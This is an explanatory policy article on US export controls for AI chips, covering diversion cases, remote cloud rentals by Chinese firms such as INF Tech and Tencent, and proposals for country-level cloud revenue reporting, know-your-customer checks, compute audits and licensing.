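# Reporting cloud revenue by customer country to monitor chip diversion and remote access

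## Chip diversion, remote access and what governments cannot see

Reporting cloud revenue by customer country is a proposed disclosure duty for firms that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Each firm would state how much rental income it earned from each country's customers over a set period. The duty would apply to US cloud providers, including specialists that rent out only AI chips. It would also apply to foreign buyers, which are firms outside the United States that buy US-designed AI chips or rent US computing power, and often rent it on to others. The duty has been proposed because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries, and there is no public figure for how much they rent.

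AI chips perform many simple calculations at once, which suits them to training and running AI models. Nvidia, a California company, is the leading designer. Under US export controls, a seller must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, before these chips go to certain places or buyers. The controls cover shipments out of the United States or between foreign countries, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country.

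BIS first imposed these controls in October 2022 and has widened them several times. Its stated reason, repeated in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is that China uses such chips to speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons, and design and test weapons, including nuclear ones. The controls are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. According to the background to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller also needs a licence to supply a company located elsewhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is in a D:5 country or Macau. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary, just as it does to supply the firm itself.

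Chinese users have still obtained the computing power by smuggling the chips and by renting them. The law has treated smuggling and renting very differently.

### Diversion

Chip diversion is the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that export rules forbid. It generally depends on false paperwork about who the buyer is.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US technology to China. All three had ties to Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors called a broker and "fixer". The controlled goods were Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips and servers containing them, according to a Reuters report in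 AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China* reports that the servers were officially going from Taiwan to companies in Southeast Asia. Investigators allege that a pass-through company hid the true customers, according to UNB's *Three charged in US with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China*.

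The scheme began around October 2023. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but were already in China. The indictment alleges that Sun helped to stage "dummy" servers and made false statements to the officer. Charges followed within about three months, but the scheme had been running for roughly two years by the time of the inspection.

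Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. The plea establishes that a scheme existed, but the $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Other cases have been far smaller. The same Fortune article describes two alleged attempts that the authorities stopped, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips.

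### Remote access

Remote access means using chips over the internet without physically holding them. The customer sends programs and data to a data centre, which sends back the results. For most purposes this is as good as owning the chips. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Tan (2026) judges rented computing power "more than sufficient" for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. Tan's exceptions are uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chip on site.

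Until November 2026 such rentals were mostly legal, for a reason BIS gave in a letter long before export controls covered AI chips. In October 2008 a company asked the agency whether export rules applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new ways of selling processing time. BIS (2009) answered that they did not. The export regulations govern items, and a firm that supplies computing power provides a service. It "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

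Under the same letter, the provider is not the exporter when a foreign customer takes the results of a computation out of the country, because the benefit goes to the customer. The customer cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States. The provider also had no duty to ask for a customer's nationality, because the service fell outside the rules. In 2014 a second company asked about software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning, since the user sends data in and gets processed data back, and no software leaves the country.

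Despite the exemption, a US person, including a company, still needed a licence to provide a service that the person *knew* would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2025 BIS explained how similar limits apply to AI. A seller may need a licence if it knows that a data centre will train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, and knows that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned exporters against "self-blinding". But a provider with no duty to ask who its customers are will seldom learn enough to trigger such rules, and they did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company.

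The 2022 chip controls adopted this distinction between goods and services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that cloud providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they used. It also noted that a Chinese cloud company could buy the restricted chips for a data centre in Virginia, because a sale within the United States is not an export.

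BIS put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* into force on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau.

### Two rentals

Newspapers revealed both of the best-documented rentals. On 12 November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Nvidia sold chips of its Blackwell generation, then its newest, to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which had already lined up INF Tech as the customer. PC Gamer, which retold the *Journal*'s findings, adds that Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government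 blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military work, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Each rack of this model holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304, consistent with the "about 2,300" in all the accounts.

The chips went to Jakarta for INF Tech to use remotely, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China". Sending them to Shanghai would have been diversion, and a crime. Lawyers called the actual arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware, and INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign companies. It is somewhat unclear whether INF Tech had started using the chips. The *Journal* described them as "ready to help" the company in a subheading reproduced by The Wire China (2025), whereas Tan wrote six months later that INF Tech was already using them.

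The second rental is larger. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that had until recently sold data analysis and marketing services. Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the newspaper as quoted by Wccftech. Later summaries, including Tan's, attribute all 15,000 chips to Tencent, which the original wording does not support. The financial magazine *Barron's* reported that the chips were for data centres in Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

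Both publications relied on unnamed people to identify Tencent, and Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied it. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) sets out the figures from Datasection's published accounts. In the year to March 2026 the company took in 33.6 billion yen (about $217 million), more than eleven times its revenue of the year before. Of that, 30.5 billion yen came from a single customer, a Tokyo firm called NauNau Japan. NauNau is an intermediary for a client that Datasection, citing a duty of confidentiality, describes only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. There is therefore documentary evidence for the size of the rental and the existence of an intermediary, but the evidence for who uses the chips comes only from press reports.

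Tencent's remarks are at least consistent with the reports. After the November 2026 rule, its president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started leasing abroad, and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Chan (2026) reported the call for the Associated Press in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

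Other deals may be larger than these. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described a plan by ByteDance, TikTok's parent, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud, with hardware that could cost over $2.5 billion. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that Aivres was again to supply the servers.

### Who sees what along the chain

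There can be five separate parties between the design of a chip and its use by a renter, and each tends to know the parties directly before and after it well but know very little about the others.

Nvidia knows how many chips it sold and to which server makers. In the INF Tech case, its own sale was to Aivres. Because its chips are scarce, Nvidia can demand to know more, and it seems to have started doing so. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company was telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia could hardly apply this threshold without seeing, in some form, how its customers' revenue splits between China and everywhere else, which would give it a rough version of the figure that governments lack.

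The server maker knows its buyer and the delivery address. In 2025, BIS advised sellers to also find out where the chips would be installed and where the ultimate parents of the buyer and the end user were headquartered. If the buyer rented out computing power, BIS suggested asking whether it would sign a statement that it was not giving companies from D:5 countries access for training AI models. Sellers were advised to treat a refusal to say whether users were headquartered in China as a warning sign. The guidance was advice on good practice, and the answers went into the seller's files with no duty under the guidance to pass them on to BIS. A seller's checks are also of little use when the people arranging the orders are taking part in the fraud, as Sun has admitted to doing.

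The firm that owns the chips knows how many are running and whom it bills, but it may not own the building they are in. Datasection, for example, arranged to put its Sydney cluster in a data centre owned by DigiCo, a property trust. Such a landlord mainly needs to know about floor space, power and cooling. Even the chips' owner has a limited view of the work done on them. Tan writes that cloud providers have the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy.

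The next party is the reseller, if there is one, and NauNau Japan must know who its client is. Datasection evidently knows too, since it can describe the client and cites confidentiality, but an owner that sells capacity wholesale may never learn who the final user is. Only the final user knows for certain what the chips did, and a final user that is itself a cloud provider, as Tencent is, may be running other people's work.

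Governments' knowledge of this chain is almost entirely limited to the early part, where goods move, and even there it was patchy. When Indosat bought its racks, a sale of this kind to Indonesia needed no licence, so BIS had no application naming the intended user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia among the five countries that the new rule added. Once the servers were in place and the rental had begun, no export was legally taking place, so there was nothing to declare.

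Host governments have been no better able to see how the chips are used. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the trip, and in June the Malaysian government was still trying to verify the press accounts, according to the AFP story *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (Fortune, 2025).

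US intelligence agencies may well know more than BIS does. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries for that reason. Tan thinks they probably also rent from data centres inside the United States, but there is much less information about this. The known cases are the deals that somebody was willing to describe to a reporter, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

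Proposals to fill the gap involve either country totals or customer-level reports. A *country total* is one provider's rental revenue from all customers of one country over one period, with no customer named. A *customer-level report* is a report to government that names individual customers or gives each one's usage. Datasection's country totals would depend on how it assigned revenue to countries. If it used the address on its invoices, its total for Japan would include the 30.5 billion yen from NauNau, and its total for China would include none of it. If it used the location of the final user, and the press reports are right, that revenue would count toward China instead. A customer-level report would name NauNau Japan, but it would name Tencent only if the law also made Datasection or NauNau identify the client behind the contract.

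## The case for reporting cloud revenue by customer country

Cloud providers bill their customers, so they already have the names, addresses and amounts needed to total their revenue by country. Reporting those totals would not forbid or delay any rental, and the government could use them to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent while export rules stop them from buying it.

Few people have argued in print specifically for reporting cloud revenue by customer country. Cassia King's article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) shows most clearly why a number is needed. It set out to estimate the amount, not to propose a remedy. It announced later articles on the government's legal powers and on know-your-customer rules, which are modelled on banking rules and create duties to verify who a customer is and who owns it.

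The closest thing to a published call for such reporting is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent. It asks Congress or the Commerce Department to adopt the know-your-customer regulation that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. It also calls for "some mechanism to force Nvidia to tell the government" who uses the chips that non-US cloud firms hold in Southeast Asia. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly calls for providers to verify who uses their systems and report this to federal authorities. These proposals all concern individual customers, but ChinaTalk also asks lawyers and policymakers to look for methods that intrude less on privacy, and reporting country totals would be one.

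### The size of the unknown

King measured computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's rating is its peak number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. The rating leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for running trained models, but comparing chips of different generations requires some common unit.

The upper bound is an estimate of all the computing power a Chinese company could conceivably rent. King started with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that uses company accounts and earnings calls to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and sales to companies that do not rent out computing power, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the share used by the leading US AI developers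 left about 11 million. After adjusting for the smaller Nvidia customers that Epoch groups as "Other", King ended at about 9 million.

Some of these steps involve a fair amount of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their chips, and cautions against assuming that OpenAI or Anthropic uses all the capacity of the clouds it rents from.

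King based the lower bound, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, on rentals that journalists have uncovered. Of the deals described in the previous section, INF Tech's 2,304 chips come to about 5,800 H100-equivalents, Datasection's 15,000 to about 37,500, and the 36,000 that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia to about 90,000. Together they equal about a fifth of King's lower bound. *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, mentions a much larger deal, under which Tencent would rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, a US cloud provider. If those are Blackwells, the deal would come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of King's lower bound.

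King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That seems optimistic, since it assumes reporters found nearly all of the large deals. ChinaTalk tried to account for the deals they missed. Its model repeatedly drew a size for each known cluster from a range of plausible values and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The median result was 1,026,000. The biggest variable was a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle.

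ChinaTalk made similar estimates for the other ways in which China gets computing power:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

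Rental is the largest source in the table, and the top of its range is three times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for legal purchases. ChinaTalk has the most confidence in the legal-purchase estimate because the companies that sell chips to China are all publicly listed, and their filings make the Chinese purchases fairly easy to work out. Epoch AI also estimates Nvidia's sales to China from reported revenue. Revenue by country has already narrowed one of the four estimates, which is probably the best evidence that country totals would be useful. Converting dollars to chips would be harder for rentals, though, because most of the legally purchased chips were models that Nvidia designed for China alone.

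A country total would help analysts estimate the Chinese share of the chips available for rent, which is where King's two bounds differ. If 9 million chips are available, 670,000 is about 7% of them and ChinaTalk's median is about 11%. Analysts can currently choose between such figures only by guessing how many deals newspapers haven't reported. The firms that own the chips could report their revenue from Chinese customers. Analysts would then have to convert dollars into chips, but that is easier than finding the deals.

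The figure may also be changing quickly. In October 2026 the *South China Morning Post* put China's remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents for the year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That forecast predates BIS's November restrictions on remote access, and nobody yet knows how far the new rule has made it out of date.

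### What a report would contain

The usefulness of country totals depends heavily on details that supporters have not yet settled publicly, starting with who must report. King estimates that the main US-headquartered cloud providers hold about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing power. That is probably a little high, because King's 16 million also includes the "Other" group, and some of those companies are presumably foreign. Even so, a handful of US firms could account for most of the chips, though not for most of the known cases. A duty on US firms alone would have missed Indosat, Datasection and Aolani, the three owners in the best-documented rentals, which are all foreign buyers.

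Including foreign buyers leads to double counting. Suppose a US provider rents chips to a Singapore firm for $100 million, and the Singapore firm re-rents them to a Chinese company for $120 million. The US provider reports $100 million from Singapore, and the Singapore firm reports $120 million from China. Adding the two reports gives $220 million for a single set of chips. The form therefore needs a separate column for revenue from customers that re-rent the capacity.

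Revenue from AI chips alone is much closer to what the export rules are about than total cloud revenue, which would be easier to produce but includes storage, email and web hosting. The total would count a Chinese retailer's online shop in the same way as the training of a military model. If only AI chip revenue is reported, the rules would have to settle some borderline cases, such as a customer who never rents a chip but pays for answers from a model that runs on the provider's chips. It would also help to report GPU-hours alongside dollars, so that analysts don't have to guess at prices. A GPU-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour.

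Quarterly reports would fit the way listed companies already keep their accounts. They would also suit the way revenue from Chinese customers is likely to change. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment. A provider's revenue from China would therefore tend to jump when a new cluster opens and then stay fairly level. Monthly reports would add little, while an annual report could show the jump many months late.

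The threshold for reporting would need to be low. If only firms with more than 5,000 AI chips had to report, a company that ran only a cluster like INF Tech's would be exempt. ChinaTalk found that Chinese use of the newer firms that specialise in AI chips is the least understood part of the market. Its author had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing these firms for capacity, but could not find out how many firms had agreed.

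Finally, firms could publish the reports or send them to BIS in confidence. Publication would let researchers and host governments use the figures, but would also show competitors where a firm's customers are. BIS could instead keep each firm's report private and publish the totals across all firms.

A report form that followed these choices might begin with the provider's name, the quarter, the number of AI chips the provider had in operation in each host country, and the rule it used to decide a customer's country.

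| Customer country | AI chip rental revenue (US$) | Part from customers that rent the capacity on (US$) | GPU-hours, by chip model | Rental revenue in previous quarter (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | | | | |
| Japan | | | | |
| Malaysia | | | | |
| Singapore | | | | |
| Each other country | | | | |
| All countries | | | | |

Strictly, only the second column is a country total. The third would have made a difference in Datasection's case. Even if Datasection assigned the NauNau money to Japan, the money would also appear in the third column, so BIS would know a very large sum had gone through an intermediary and could ask who the intermediary was acting for.

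### Arguments for the reports

The United States has been making policy on remote access without baseline data on how much of it occurs. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, submitted on BIS's October 2023 chip rule, argued that the drawbacks of restricting remote access outweighed the benefits. One reason it gave was that the number of Chinese entities seeking controlled chips through US providers was "likely minimal" while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed small. This estimate may well have been right at the time, but no published figure could confirm it or show when it stopped being true.

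By contrast, the government can count the chips it allows Chinese companies to buy. Licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, King notes, and in May 2026 there was no equivalent cap on renting. Tencent's reported deal with Oracle exceeds that cap. In ChinaTalk's demand-side article of the same title, Nick Corvino concludes that policymakers debating whether to close cloud loopholes should have a concrete sense of how much computing power China's AI companies need.

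The November 2026 rule makes a baseline more urgent. No public figure will show whether the rule reduces Chinese rentals by a tenth or by nine tenths. Country totals could show this if the first report also covered several quarters before 19 November 2026. Firms would have to go back through old invoices to produce those earlier figures.

A second argument is that totals protect customers' privacy. A company's use of AI chips reveals something about its plans, and it may not want a government, let alone a competitor, to see the details. A total hides each customer when it combines many of them, but not when there is only one. Datasection earned about 90% of its revenue in the year to March 2026 from NauNau, so its total for Japan would be roughly NauNau's bill. Official statisticians routinely withhold figures that would reveal a single company's data, and BIS could protect customers from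 public exposure by doing the same in anything it published. BIS would still see those figures itself, so totals would hide most customers from the government, but not all.

In their December 2023 comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan stated that providers can measure how much computing power each customer uses through standard billing practices. A country total needs less detail than this. However, Heim and Egan treated identifying the end user as a separate matter, for which they recommended know-your-customer checks. Their comment is therefore good evidence that providers know how much each customer uses, but weaker evidence that they know customers' nationalities.

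ChinaTalk asked all four major US cloud companies what percentage of their computing power served firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. They may have the figure and want to keep it private, or they may never have calculated it. King was unsure whether they track it. Any provider should be able to produce a first version of the revenue breakdown from invoice addresses. The cost would rise the further the rules required providers to look beyond the invoice.

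The reports could also give investigators leads. Aolani Cloud was operating about $100 million worth of hardware when the *Wall Street Journal* reported its $2.5 billion plan for ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. It had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. If a firm growing on this scale for a Chinese customer assigned the revenue to China, its reported China total would be many times larger than the quarter before, and BIS could see the increase without waiting for a press report.

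Such a jump would not have been evidence of a crime, since the rental was legal. It would matter more under the November 2026 rule, because whether a seller needs a licence now depends on what it knows about a data centre's customers. If a seller shipped without a licence, and the data centre's owner then reported a sudden rise in Chinese revenue, BIS would have good reason to ask what the seller had known. An owner could try to hide a Chinese customer by putting the revenue in another row, but that row would then jump, and a tenfold rise in demand from a small country would also look odd.

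Country totals might also help to find smuggled chips, even though nobody openly rents them out. A foreign buyer that acquired thousands of chips to rent out should have revenue to match. If it reports very little, the chips may be idle, in use by the firm itself, or they may have been moved elsewhere. For this check, the firm's total revenue across all countries matters more than its revenue from China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so there would be many to look for. People willing to set up dummy servers for an inspector would presumably invent revenue as well, but they would have to invent customers and payments to support it every quarter, which is harder than staging a display for a single visit.

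### Nvidia's 51% requirement

On 3 November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese companies, citing five people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia had not imposed such a restriction before. It gave the instruction orally, through its sales force and regional teams, and applied it only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked about it. According to ServerNews, the requirement covers Nvidia's customers worldwide, not just those in Asia.

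The sales and regional teams also check that customers comply, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* story. None of these accounts describes what customers have to show these teams.

To comply, a provider has to calculate its sales to Chinese companies as a share of its total sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, this means operators must now track the Chinese proportion of their overall business. Both the sales to Chinese companies and the total are less clear than they look.

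It is unclear what the limit measures, because most of the reports refer to "services" while Udinmwen's article calls the requirement a revenue threshold. Suppose a provider rents 60 older chips to Chinese customers at $2 an hour each and 40 newer ones to other customers at $4 an hour each. Chinese customers would account for 60% of its GPU-hours but only 43% of its revenue, so the provider would break the limit only if it were measured in GPU-hours.

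It is also unclear whether existing contracts count toward the limit. Suppose a provider has rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese company until 2031 and now wants to buy 5,000 more. If Nvidia applies the limit to the provider's whole business, the provider will exceed it even if it rents none of the new chips to Chinese customers. If Nvidia applies the limit only to the new chips, the provider can rent up to 2,450 of them to Chinese customers. In either case, the provider must decide whether a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is a Chinese customer, and reporting revenue totals by country would raise the same question.

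Nvidia's requirement is some evidence that reporting is feasible, because Nvidia knows its customers' business well and would have little reason to set a limit they could not measure. The one customer reaction is consistent with this. According to ServerNews, a Singapore company said that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business because it is hard to find clients with no link to China. The account does not mention any difficulty in counting customers.

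But a 49% limit requires much less information than a report does. The provider has to separate customers into only two groups, Chinese and non-Chinese, whereas a report needs a total for every country. It also only has to know whether it is under the limit, not the exact share. If Chinese customers rent around a tenth of the available chips, most large US providers can be confident they comply without calculating anything. The limit puts pressure on firms in places like Singapore and Malaysia that depend on Chinese demand, and only they have much reason to count carefully.

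Nvidia can also enforce its demand by refusing to sell, an option a government lacks without new rules. ServerNews reports that Nvidia did something similar when it drew up a list of approved organisations that had passed its checks against resale to China, and that its number of Asian customers fell by more than half as a result. A provider that wants the next generation of chips has a strong reason to give Nvidia whatever figure it asks for, but no such reason to give the figure to BIS. Since Nvidia made its demand orally, there may also be no document for BIS to request.

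## The case for naming customers and licensing access instead

BIS might learn from a country total that a provider earned $400 million from Chinese customers in one quarter. If a missile laboratory spent $2 million of that, the total would look much the same without it. Even if BIS did suspect something, the total would give it no power to stop the rental.

People who favour stricter measures therefore want the government to know who the large customers are and how much computing they use, and some also want it to have the power to refuse them access. Researchers designed a scheme of identity checks in 2023, the Commerce Department drafted its own version in 2024, and the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement.

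### Identity checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted banks' know-your-customer rules to firms that rent out AI chips. They wanted the checks to apply only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. They measured computing in total arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Since a customer could reach the threshold through several smaller purchases, providers would have to keep a running total for each customer.

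Above the threshold, a provider would record the customer's registration details, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control a company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet capacity to. It would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk might include a place on the Entity List, directors with strong ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, or money of unclear origin.

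Most names would therefore stay with the provider. The government would have a short list of worrying customers but would not know how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total.

Egan and Heim thought rentals were easier to control than chips. Once a chip has gone to China, the United States can't take it back or control how it is used, whereas a provider can cut off a rental at any time. But they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected US providers to lose market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They suggested requiring licences only for companies on the Entity List, and only above the threshold. They argued that the government would first need to see more of what was going on, whichever policy it chose. That argument supports country totals nearly as well as identity checks.

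They acknowledged that a provider can ask what a customer is doing but can't easily confirm the answer, because training a model and running one can both keep many chips busy. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which hides the customer's data from the provider itself. The two authors suggested judging from the number of chips, how they are networked and the hours of use, all of which a provider knows from the order.

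A customer could also split a large project among several accounts or providers so that each part stayed below the threshold. Bank customers did the same thing once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Providers could catch some of this by sharing information, though US competition law may limit what they can share. Splitting affects country totals less, since ten small accounts together bring in as much revenue as one large one. The totals would still be inaccurate if some of those accounts were in the name of a company in another country.

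### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed know-your-customer rules for US cloud providers on 29 January 2024. The proposal began with a 2021 order by President Trump on foreign hackers who rented US servers. In September 2021, the department first asked for comments on how to carry out the order, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a second concern, the training of dangerous models.

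The checks would have covered any US firm renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers could run their own software. There was no minimum size. A foreign customer trying out a small server for free would have gone through the same process as one renting 10,000 AI chips. Egan and Heim had recommended the opposite a few months before.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect:

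- its name, address and beneficial owners
- the places from which it would use the service
- its means of payment
- the internet addresses from which it logged in

The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. US providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to drop any reseller that failed to fix known problems within 30 days.

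These records would have stayed with the provider unless the government had a reason to ask for them. Each year the provider would have sent the department a certificate describing its methods and listing its number of customers, its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts it could not verify. The certificate would also have had to describe the provider's "customer bases in foreign jurisdictions". This is the closest the proposal came to a country total, and it did not require revenue figures.

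The department would have routinely received customers' names only when a foreign customer trained a certain kind of AI model. A provider would have had 15 days to report after learning of a transaction that "results or could result" in a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, and the type of chip. If the customer had gone through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have reported to the US provider, which would have passed the report on within 30 days of the transaction. A provider could also have had to report partway through a project, if a model turned out to be more capable than the customer had planned.

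It was unclear which models would count. Tim Fist, a think-tank researcher whose analysis appears in Welch (2024), *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, noted that the only numerical test in the text was "at least tens of billions of parameters" (a model's adjustable numbers). The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Fist thought billing records would often be enough to identify a training run, since a customer using 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably training a model. But Fist expected that anyone able to pay for such a run could also afford shell companies and false identification. And a French AI company might not want to describe its models to a US cloud provider that competed with it.

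The proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce tell US providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for customers throughout a country. The Secretary could have done this only on grounds of malicious cyber activity, not simply because a Chinese company was renting chips it was not allowed to buy. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply.

The proposal also would not have covered the best-documented rentals. Indosat and Datasection are foreign companies that own their chips, so they are neither US providers nor resellers of a US provider's service. The proposal would have covered Tencent's reported deal with Oracle.

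The department never tested any of this. Its rule was still a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI. ChinaTalk has called for the department to adopt the rule, which implies that it remained a proposal.

### Measuring what each customer used

Under both of these schemes, a provider would report some customers and say nothing about the rest. An audit of every large customer's use would give a fuller picture. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this a "compute provisioning audit" and think BIS could introduce one within about a year. For each customer, the provider would calculate:

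Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI training. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and runs them at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁴ operations.

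The provider would add up the chip-hours from each customer's jobs and check the total against its bills. The customer in this example used 720,000 GPU-hours. If the provider had billed for 5 million GPU-hours in the half-year, but its customer records added up to only 4.28 million, somebody would have to explain the missing 720,000. Twice a year the provider would send each customer's total and the supporting records to BIS or an approved auditor.

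Utilisation is the weak point of the formula, because a provider that can't measure it may use a default figure or estimate it from the chips' power consumption. Assuming 50% instead of 30% raises the result by two thirds, even though the customer rented the same chips for the same time. If BIS mainly wants to know how much capacity a customer had, GPU-hours are more reliable.

The check against billed hours would expose a provider that left a customer out, but not one that recorded the customer under a false name, since the hours would still add up. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, by which they mean that a sophisticated company could get around it. They also warn that a customer could spread its work across several providers, and suggest that providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. Because the audits would be fairly intrusive, Avellar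 and Grunewald would limit them to large customers in places with a high risk of misuse. BIS would need staff or outside auditors to examine the reports, and it has no system for accrediting auditors.

The same check could work for country totals. If a provider reported GPU-hours by country, the figures should add up to all the hours it had billed, and the sum would fall short if a customer were left out of every country's total.

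Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit for a restriction they imagined BIS might one day impose, which would limit how much computing a foreign cloud provider could sell to certain customers, as a condition of buying US chips. The November 2026 rule introduced something close to this a few months after they wrote.

### From reports to licences

A report usually reaches the government after the rental has begun. If Chinese engineers finish training a model in March and the provider reports in June, BIS can do little about that model. Under a licence requirement, the firms involved have to apply before the rental begins, and BIS can refuse or attach conditions.

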